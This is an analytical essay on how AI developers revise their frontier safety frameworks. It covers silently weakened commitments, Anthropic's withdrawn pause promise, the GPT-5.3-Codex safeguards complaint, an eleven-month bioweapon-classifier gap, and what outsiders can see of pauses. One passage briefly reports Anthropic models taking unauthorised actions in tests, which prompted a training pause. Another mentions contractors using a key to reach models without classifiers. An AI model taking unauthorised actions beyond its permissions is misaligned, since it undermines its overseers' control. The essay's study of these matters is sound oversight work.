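In *Silent Revision*, Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure how much readers could learn about revisions from the developers' own accounts of them. The paper covers 43 framework texts from twelve developers, along with their changelogs, redlines and announcements. Only seven of the twelve had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven, counting a commitment once for each pair in which it appeared.

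A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- its threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how firmly it binds the developer
- how much the developer discloses
- what follows from a result

"Will" is firmer than "aim to", which is firmer than "may". Google DeepMind, for instance, first wrote that it "will" update its safety cases (its arguments that a model's risks are low enough), and later that it "may" do so if it thinks this necessary.

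Zhu then asked what someone who read only the developer's account would know about each change. Meta wrote in its change log that its response to a "high" risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu counted that weakening as announced. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. It described the change as "adjusting the update cadence" without saying whether the cadence would be faster or slower, so Zhu counted it as partially announced. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", and reduced this to a discretionary clause on outside testing. It did not mention the change in any of the twelve items in its changelog, so Zhu counted it as silent.

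These categories give two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Developers had published some account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate counts both groups and is 252 ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

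| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
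| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0 had 86 material changes, the most in the study. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes Anthropic did not announce at all, is 31%.

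One of the 27 was the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2 the list had one entry, the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks. One of the 31 was the loss of the rule that a fourfold rise in effective compute would lead to a full assessment. Anthropic announced its new reporting schedule without saying it had dropped this rule. Its account of the revision was by far the longest in the study, at more than 14,000 words, and much of it explained why the company was loosening promises it had made on its own. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 did better because much of it was a list of changes.

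xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu's rates don't apply to it. That shouldn't count in its favour. If xAI's 88 material changes are added to the total as silent ones, the strict rate for all twelve pairs rises to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. In one of those changes, in June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying in the MASK honesty test with a general criterion for acceptable risk.

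### Weaker promises and vaguer announcements

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out new commitments, and counting every one as a strengthening lowers it to about 48%. The frameworks did gain promises while many of the old ones got weaker, but the 48% figure is probably too generous to the developers, since a new promise may require little of them. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

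On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening. But when they did bring up the subject of a change, they more often failed to state its direction if the promise had become weaker.

The comparison includes only 54 strengthenings, two of them from OpenAI. Still, the gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions with an account. If it made no difference whether a change was a strengthening or a weakening, and the revisions were independent, the chance of a gap in that direction in at least seven of the eight would be about 1 in 28.

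These results may partly reflect how the commitments were coded. Claude models did the first pass and all the repeat coding, and Zhu was the only human coder. Zhu also wrote the rules, decided the disputed cases and had a stake in the hypothesis. Two Claude models other than the one used for the first pass recoded a sample of fifty commitments and agreed almost perfectly on which changes were material. They agreed much less with Zhu on whether a developer had announced a change. Agreement there was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

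Most of those disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced". The line between "partially announced" and "silent" also moved during the study. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, and the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore steadier, but it drops to 49% when counted by document section instead of by commitment. It seems safe to conclude that readers of the developers' accounts miss roughly half or more of the material changes.

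Leaving a change out of a changelog doesn't show an intent to hide it. Someone who writes a changelog for a long document will list what seemed important and may honestly forget the rest. Zhu also didn't measure revisions to safety rules in other industries, so there is nothing to compare the rates with.

Developers had also replaced nine files without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as the corrected spelling of a contributor's surname. But Meta's version 1.1, first published in February 2025, had different rules by late March, so two people who cite it may be quoting different promises. Meta had narrowed the document's scope, apparently to exclude models that merely match the most capable ones. It had also changed the condition for withholding a model, from enabling "a catastrophic outcome" to enabling "a threat scenario".

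### Google's missing "2x"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published on 4 February, set a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reached it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published on 22 September, required that the model "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

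The missing "2x" is the easiest change to spot, but it may not be the most important. It was only an example, and under Zhu's coding rules a developer can drop an example introduced by "e.g." without making a material change. But while the number was there, a critic who measured a doubling could have argued that the threshold had been met. Now Google can answer that a doubling isn't substantial.

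Google also removed the baseline's dates, which could matter more. The more AI progress has already sped up, the more Google can raise the threshold by choosing a later baseline. Suppose AI progressed at a rate of 1 from 2020 to 2024 and 1.5 in 2025 (these numbers are invented). Doubling the old baseline gives a threshold of 2, but if Google uses 2025 as its "historical" rate, the threshold is 3.

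Removing "can" also means that a model reaches the threshold later. Under version 2.0, a model counted once it was able to accelerate research, even if no one had yet used it for that. Under version 3.0, the acceleration must already have happened, so Google has to wait for the kind of lagging evidence that Anthropic later warned its investors about.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, where they wrote that Google had "sharpened" the definitions of its critical capability levels, the company's name for its thresholds. They didn't mention the figure, the dates or the word "can". Version 3.0 lists the earlier versions by date but doesn't describe what changed. Zhu counted the change as a partially announced weakening, which seems right.

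The word "sharpened" was fair for some of the other definitions, but readers couldn't have worked out from it what had changed. Version 2.0 set its higher research threshold at a model that could automate "the AI R&D pipeline", and version 3.0 describes this more concretely as the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities. Google also changed the cyberattack threshold in two ways. It dropped the requirement that a model cut an attacker's costs at least tenfold, and it now compares the model with having no generative AI at all instead of with the AI tools of 2024, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

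Google also dropped a sentence that had appeared in version 2.0, which said its response to an alert might include putting deployment or further development "on hold" until it had adequate protections. Version 3.0 instead lists the conditions under which Google considers it acceptable to go ahead, so readers have to infer that it would otherwise stop.

Google didn't restore the "2x" in version 3.1, though that version was the first to include an itemised list of changes. Google announced the revision by adding a section to the September 2025 post and marking the page as updated. Anyone checking what Google told readers in September now needs old copies of both the announcement and the framework.

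### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, about six weeks after *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). Anthropic described only one change, to a footnote on its ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

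The standard's old wording excluded only people who were both highly sophisticated and working for a foreign state, while the new wording excluded anyone who was either sophisticated or working for a foreign state. Anthropic counted insiders as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process model weights. It hasn't published how many employees that covers, but it could be a large share of the technical staff, since the company's main work is training models.

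On 22 May, eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time and released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that stolen weights add little to the danger the standard was meant to address, that of novices getting help with weapons. Critics replied that a stolen model could spread widely. They also said that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that leaves out these employees may not protect against criminals either. The second point seems stronger, because Anthropic still promised protection against organised cybercrime.

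Anthropic disclosed this revision by publishing a redline and a summary that gave the old and new scope. But outsiders couldn't see how much Anthropic knew about Opus 4 when it changed the text.

Anthropic later reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests. Some of these tests took weeks, so the company probably had some results by 14 May. But outsiders don't know when it decided that it could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, or when it checked its security against the standard, so they can't tell how the change came about. Anthropic may have found that it needed ASL-3, realised that its security fell short of the old requirement and lowered it. It may have met the old requirement but wanted a scope it could defend over the long term. Or it may have settled the wording before it reached a decision about Opus 4.

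By the time of the activation, Anthropic had also introduced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. These limits would slow down an insider as well as a hacker, so they are weak evidence that the company had not given up on defending against insiders, but they don't show that it met the old standard.

The closeness of the dates is somewhat suspicious, but an honest company would also tend to make changes just before the deadline. A company about to apply a standard for the first time has to read it closely, and will find problems that nobody noticed while the standard was hypothetical. The direction of the changes is better evidence. Close reading should turn up some rules that are too weak as well as some that are too strict. A developer that only ever relaxes its rules at the last minute therefore deserves less trust, though one footnote is not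 enough to establish that pattern.

The same question came up twice in 2026. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May, and in June it judged, with uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5 was below it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and an entry in the compliance document's changelog implies that this version altered the automated-research threshold. The disputed August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, one week later. The timing could easily be coincidental in both cases, because Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July, so almost any date in that period fell within about six weeks of a revision.

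Anthropic gave readers more information before it changed its policy in February 2026. On 10 February, it wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then one of its thresholds. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. Readers could object to the new version, but they already knew that Anthropic's models had been getting close to a threshold in the old one.

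### When a revision is a correction

Some rules need changing because they prove impossible to follow. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later the company admitted that it had no technique for predicting such a margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted more time to bring out what the models could do. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. An outsider could accurately describe the longer interval as allowing better testing or as halving the number of tests.

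Developers wrote these frameworks before the dangerous models existed and warned readers to expect changes. Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory, Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and METR expected developers to amend their policies as they learned more about the risks. If companies could never correct their promises, they would probably make vaguer ones.

Zhu found more changes that loosened the rules than tightened them, whereas one might expect about as many of each if developers were only correcting mistakes. But the early promises may have been too strict on average, because companies made them before they knew what keeping them would require. Some revisions also tighten the rules. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind raised the recommended security for models that cross its weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds, partly to protect against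 insiders, the group that Anthropic had partly excluded a year earlier.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening without a change log and reasons for each change. The reasons have to be specific enough to check. For example, other researchers can dispute "we found that no available test can measure this margin" more easily than "we sharpened our definitions".

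### Redlines, archives and older rules

A redline shows every change of wording, whether or not the developer thinks it matters. Zhu examined the redlined revision of Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Four weakened a commitment and the fifth added one. Someone who read only Anthropic's written summaries would have missed one of the changes completely and would have known only the subject of another.

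This redline marked 15 passages, six of them editorial, without distinguishing those six from the rest. After a complete rewrite, nearly all the text in a redline is marked, so it isn't much use. That may be why Anthropic, which published redlines for five of the eight revisions Zhu lists, didn't publish one for version 3.0. For a rewrite, readers need a table that gives each old commitment, its replacement if there is one, and whether it became stronger or weaker. Zhu wants developers to be required to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. California's law and the EU's code already require some explanation of revisions, but neither requires such a list.

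A list like that still depends on the developer's opinion of what is material, so outsiders need the old texts too. Zhu gathered 35 files from the developers and 14 from the Internet Archive, and recorded a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Three known versions of Anthropic's compliance framework were no longer available. AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, also has a copy of *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. A single copy can't show whether a developer later replaced the file under the same label, so someone has to keep checking, as the Midas Project does with its log of edits to AI companies' policies.

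None of this answers the question about timing, but a developer could answer it by publishing, with each redline, when it began drafting the change, which relevant test results it had by then, and whether any model was under assessment. It could keep the results themselves private. If Anthropic had done this in May 2025, outsiders would know which of the possible histories was true.

A stricter remedy is to judge each model by the policy version in force when its training began. The developer could still amend the policy, but a looser rule would apply only to models it hadn't started training. Clinical trial researchers register what they will measure before they see any data for much the same reason. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to judge Opus 4 by version 2.1 or an older one, because it began training the model before 14 May 2025. The company's security would have had to protect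 against sophisticated insiders who weren't working for a state.

The rule would need some exceptions. A developer that finds a mistake should be able to tighten its rules at once, so the delay should apply only to changes that loosen them. The rule would also have to define when training starts, because developers build new models from older ones and keep training them for months. A company could begin a small run early to lock in a lenient version. Developers would have to publish their start dates, which competitors would like to know. The rule doesn't quite fit thresholds for a company's overall rate of progress, such as Anthropic's research threshold. For those, the fairest version to use would be the one in force at the start of the period the company is measuring.

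## When a commitment counts as kept, broken, excused or withdrawn

Once outsiders know which version of a conditional promise applied to a model, they can ask in which of five ways the promise ended. In three of them, the developer never does what it promised but can still argue that it kept its word.

| Outcome | What happened | What an outsider needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Kept when triggered | A model met the condition and the developer acted as promised | The text in force, and whether the action was complete and lasted |
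| Never triggered | No model met the condition | Results for every model, including those used only inside the company |
| Excused | A model met the condition, but an exception in the text applied | Whether the exception's own conditions were true |
| Broken | A model met the condition, no exception applied, and the developer didn't act as promised | All of the above |
| Withdrawn | The developer removed the promise before any model met the condition | When it did so, and how close its models were by then |

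For most promises to pause, outsiders know only that the developer hasn't reported reaching the threshold that would require a pause. Its models may still be below that threshold, or it may have crossed it and broken its promise without saying so publicly.

A verdict of "kept" can also be open to doubt. Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is probably the best example of a developer keeping a conditional promise when the condition arose. But Anthropic had loosened the security standard eight days earlier, and in August 2026 it disclosed that one of the safeguards had been missing from part of its operations for most of a year.

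### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

Anthropic's first policy promised to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic also described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. GovAI took this commitment to imply a pause. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that language.

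The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans are fairly modest. They include keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons, publishing risk reports and working towards the Roadmap goals. The standards for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

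Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic must do at least as well as those competitors or delay until it can.

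Anthropic has to delay if it is far ahead of everyone, or if all its close competitors are careful. If even one close competitor is careless, neither provision requires a delay. Anthropic also makes a weaker promise that applies when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It will make "a significant effort" to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay anything.

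To check the old promise, an outsider needed to know about Anthropic's models and safeguards. Checking the new one also requires knowing about competitors' unreleased models and how well those companies protect them. Anthropic doesn't have most of this information about competitors either, so it would be very hard to show that Anthropic had broken the new promise.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company can't make the world safe by stopping. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also wrote that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, that ambiguous test results gave the company a weak case for asking others to act, and that one company might find some of the later safeguards impossible to build. As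 an example of such a safeguard, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible".

That example is a little misleading. RAND's remark was about SL5, but the old policy left its later levels largely undefined, and according to GovAI its next security standard corresponded to RAND's SL4, one level lower. SL4 would still be hard to reach, since it is meant to stop states from stealing a model, but the remark about SL5 doesn't show that this next step was impossible.

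It would have been easier for Anthropic to define the missing levels so loosely that it would always comply, and outsiders might then have recorded the promise as kept. Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's intended spirit. It deserves credit for withdrawing the promise publicly instead.

### Whether the withdrawal broke a promise

The case against Anthropic is that it promised to pause, let people rely on the promise, and dropped it when keeping it began to look expensive. Any pause would be expensive, so a promise that holds only until the expense becomes apparent isn't worth much. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024, as Gallagher recalls, that companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient".

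Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company used a power it had reserved from the beginning, since the policy always allowed for changes and set out a procedure for making them. The policy also contained an exception that applied if competitors were careless. Anthropic announced the change openly, before it had declared any model to be over a threshold that would have forced it to stop.

Both sides accept that the text allowed some exceptions. The 2023 version had a narrow one for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it into the exception for careless competitors. GovAI concludes that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle, which is partly why it was less troubled by the change.

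But Anthropic didn't rely on the exception. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while others go on, had not yet arisen. The old exception also assumed that Anthropic would add only a little to the risk a competitor had already created. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the first of his two posts on the new policy, points out that Anthropic may now be the first to reach a dangerous threshold and still go ahead. The emergency exception doesn't excuse that. If Anthropic was entitled to do what it did, it was because it had the power to amend the policy.

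Mowshowitz also collects most of the evidence on who relied on the promise. When a critic complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted to break it. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thinks this made it socially acceptable to work at Anthropic.

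Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and that he never claimed they wouldn't move. His words can be read that way, but most readers at the time would have understood them differently. Habryka's evidence is weaker because it is one critic's memory of private conversations. He also says that Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite, had always described the policy to him as a looser commitment, so even people close to the company seem to have heard different things. Still, GovAI, which is friendlier to the new policy, also says that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

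It is harder to show that anyone acted differently because of that impression. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He says the policy became the new reassurance after Anthropic abandoned that idea. Other developers copied the policy's structure, which Anthropic counts among its successes, but there is no sign they did so because they expected Anthropic to pause.

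People who relied on the promise could also have read the amendment clause. Normally, only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if its maker can cancel it at will. A duty to give notice can be enough to keep it from being illusory, because other people then have some time to react. The value of Anthropic's promise therefore depended partly on how hard it was to amend.

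Replacing version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 wasn't very hard for Anthropic, because nobody outside its own governance had to agree. Version 2.2 called for the board's approval and consultation with the Trust, but neither the text of version 3.0 nor the announcement records either step. Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to publish a new text before it took effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February, the day it took effect, so the public had a few hours' notice at most. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to publish a new text on the day it takes effect.

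Anthropic had also promised to log the differences. The changelog entry for version 3.0 calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which by Zhu's count omitted 27 of the 86 material changes. None of this makes the amendment invalid, but people outside the company got very little notice, which was one of the few protections they had.

On balance, Anthropic seems to have validly withdrawn the written promise and broken the stronger one that some of its employees had been making in conversation. The company is partly responsible for the stronger promise, since it benefited from the impression those employees gave and didn't correct it.

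Whether Anthropic was right to change its mind is a separate question. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for the broken promise. GovAI at first reacted rather negatively, but later concluded that being honest about the limits was better than leaving in place a commitment Anthropic wouldn't follow. It still thinks something was lost, because a pause would have been a credible warning that the risks were serious. GovAI doubts that a report admitting to high risk would get the same reaction if the company carried on regardless.

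Mowshowitz expects the new policy to let Anthropic use careless competitors as an excuse for almost anything. He has promised that if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period, he will say publicly that he was wrong.

The old promise might soon have taken effect. In November 2026, less than nine months after the withdrawal, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research. GovAI traces that threshold to the higher of two research thresholds in the old policy, the one Karnofsky worried would force a pause. Anthropic's security was still far from able to stop state hackers. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, notes that the company put the most capable of them outside the scope of its protections and said no frontier developer could stop them. Anthropic has edited the threshold since February, and its determination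 relied on forecasts, so the old trigger might not have been met on the same day, but Anthropic would at least have had to consider whether to stop.

### Exceptions and the facts they depend on

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, has an exception much like Anthropic's old one. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

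Outsiders could check much of this. They would know about the competitor's release and OpenAI's announcement, and they could try to jailbreak both models to compare their protections. They couldn't check OpenAI's judgement about overall risk. Still, this is one of the better exceptions, because OpenAI couldn't properly use it in secret.

Meta's 2025 promise to stop development had an exception built into its trigger. It covered only a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so it did not apply if the threat was already possible without that model. Outsiders can test what other companies' released models do, but only Meta knows what its own unreleased model adds.

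Meta's condition for stopping includes the word "uniquely", so if two companies reached the same dangerous capability in the same month, neither would have to stop under that wording. Meta could also wait for the obligation to lapse, since a model that is unique in January may have rivals by June. Because uniqueness is part of the condition, Meta would never have to announce that it was using an exception, and outsiders would see only a promise that was never triggered.

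xAI's 2025 wording, that it "may temporarily" shut down a system, leaves almost nothing to check. "May" gives xAI permission to act and doesn't oblige it to. Someone with complete access to the company's records could establish that a model posed a "material and unjustifiable" risk and that xAI left it running, and xAI still wouldn't have broken the sentence.

Meta and xAI have revised their frameworks since SaferAI's study, so anyone judging a release needs the version that was in force when it came out.

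Developers may also make exceptions that their written policies don't mention. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), says he takes these policies seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because a company rushing to release a model will find reasons not to count it.

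### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, depends on whether one of these unwritten exceptions existed. The group says that classifying the model as High in cybersecurity also required OpenAI to have safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI released it without adequate ones.

Most alleged breaches are hard to assess because nobody outside the company knows whether the model met the condition. In this case, OpenAI announced the classification itself and came close to conceding that its safeguards fell short. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI says it is "activating associated safeguards", but according to Gallagher, it acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

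OpenAI called the rule's wording ambiguous and read it as covering only models with long-range autonomy, while Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic of the company, thought the wording was clear.

Even if OpenAI is right about the ambiguity, that may not help it much. When a contract is ambiguous, courts sometimes read it against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. The case for doing so is stronger here, because OpenAI also applies the rule to itself and profits from the release. One objection is that this would punish companies for publishing detailed rules, since a developer with a vaguer framework would have faced no complaint. But OpenAI could have amended the text before the release so that everyone knew what it was promising.

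OpenAI's best evidence would be internal guidance that treated long-range autonomy as a condition before anyone knew how GPT-5.3-Codex would score. In that case, the promise was never triggered. If that reading first appeared alongside the model's results, it looks more like an exception OpenAI added when it needed one. On the public evidence, the complaint is stronger than the reply. Gallagher doesn't report an official ruling, and notes that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

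### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's lapse was more clear-cut, though outsiders learned of it only because the company disclosed it. From May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them, providing feedback that Anthropic uses in model development.

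According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording anything the classifiers would have caught.

Whether this broke a promise depends on which rule covered the contractors. Since version 2.0, Anthropic's policy had allowed lighter protections for internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users". In these cases, it required access controls and monitoring instead of the full standard for products on general sale. Anthropic could argue that the lighter protections applied to contractors working on its models.

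But Anthropic doesn't seem to have met the lighter rule either. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic reported that many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers the safeguards were meant for. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer. The flag had also switched off the records that reviewers would have used for monitoring. So Anthropic very likely broke its commitment on these platforms under either rule, apparently without knowing it.

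The gap also continued after Anthropic replaced the policy under which it began. In February, Anthropic promised in version 3.0 to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections, and listed the classifiers among them. It closed the gap about two months later. The risk report that accompanied version 3.0 didn't cover the contractor platforms.

The Next Web and the security blogger explain how the gap worked but not how Anthropic found it. In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that, for about two weeks, gave them access without the biological classifiers to models outside their work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. Investigating one problem may have exposed the other, but neither source connects them.

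Anthropic then looked for misuse of the gap. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

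This is reasonably good evidence that nothing terrible happened. It depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the worst transcripts, because staff read only a small part of what it flagged and the accounts mention no human check of what it passed. Anthropic was also reassured that most conversations were short, since building a weapon would take weeks of sustained help. But someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations, as the 133 million exchanges average about 2,700 for each of the 50,000 people.

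Anthropic kept a different promise by disclosing all this on schedule in its August report, about four months after the gap closed. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic's risk reports to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards the company has described. Anthropic also revised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The policy didn't require it to tell the public sooner. When staff report a breach that turns out to involve a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell its board, but the policy states only that it "may" tell the public.

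For those eleven months, an outsider would have recorded the ASL-3 commitment as kept. Jailbreakers could test the commercial product, where the classifiers were running, but couldn't reach the contractor platforms. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from any rival about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether other developers have had similar gaps.

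## What outsiders can see of a pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had slowed its work in several ways, and reporters gave different accounts of what it had paused. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was delaying the release of its latest model for six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that it was delaying training by at least six weeks. Amodei had announced both delays, but the six weeks applied only to training. The pause in releases had no end date and would last until Anthropic improved the classifiers that block misuse.

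The confusion is easy to understand, because a developer can pause four different activities and carry on with the rest.

| What the developer pauses | Traces outside the company | What can continue unseen | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of a model | Customers can't use it | Internal use, more training, access for chosen partners | The missing product, plus safeguard test results and the earlier launch plan |
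| Use of a model by its own staff | Almost none, apart from leaks | Use by a few approved teams | Records of who had access and when |
| Training of a new model | Perhaps a later release, months afterwards | Smaller runs, experiments, further training of older models | Records of what ran on the company's chips |
| Use of a model to build its successors | None | The same research with older models | Logs of the model's work, and the date its training ended |

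Outsiders can directly observe that a company has withdrawn a model from use, but not that it has stopped a training run. On 12 June 2026, the White House barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company had to disable both for everyone, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. Any customer could have confirmed within minutes that the models were unavailable. When a training run stops, even the data centre's electricity use may not fall, because the company can use the chips for other work.

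The public seems to have learned of Anthropic's previous training pause only because the company chose to disclose it. After its models took unauthorised actions in tests, Anthropic stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks. Mills and Sabin reported the pause on 1 September, when Anthropic disclosed it. Most of the training had already resumed by then.

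### The steps Anthropic announced in November

The November announcement covered all four kinds of pause, along with a transfer of staff.

| Step or claim | Status | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models paused until misuse classifiers improve | Visible from outside | Whether Anthropic would otherwise have launched anything yet |
| Full internal deployment of one model delayed | Checkable with inside access | How widely staff would otherwise have used it |
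| Pretraining of the next model to begin in January | Checkable with inside access | How much other training continues until then |
| Pretraining would otherwise have begun in November | Partly resting on the company's word | Whether the earlier date was realistic |
| More than 100 further staff moved to safety and security work | Checkable with inside access | How long they will stay |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Checkable with inside access | Which models count |
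| No incident prompted the training delay | Resting on the company's word | Whether anything else did |
| Anthropic will extend the training delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory | Resting on the company's word | What would count as satisfactory |

The release pause is visible, but outsiders can't yet tell it apart from an ordinary gap between products. Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so few people would have expected another frontier model by the end of November. Amodei said that some launches had slipped, and the old launch plans would show which ones and by how much.

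The staff moves may be the biggest sacrifice. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. That would mostly have slowed new product features, while the later moves take people off building more capable models. The earlier teams had to meet security criteria, which an inspector could check, before they could go back. The dozens who moved more recently were moved "indefinitely", which could mean years or a few months.

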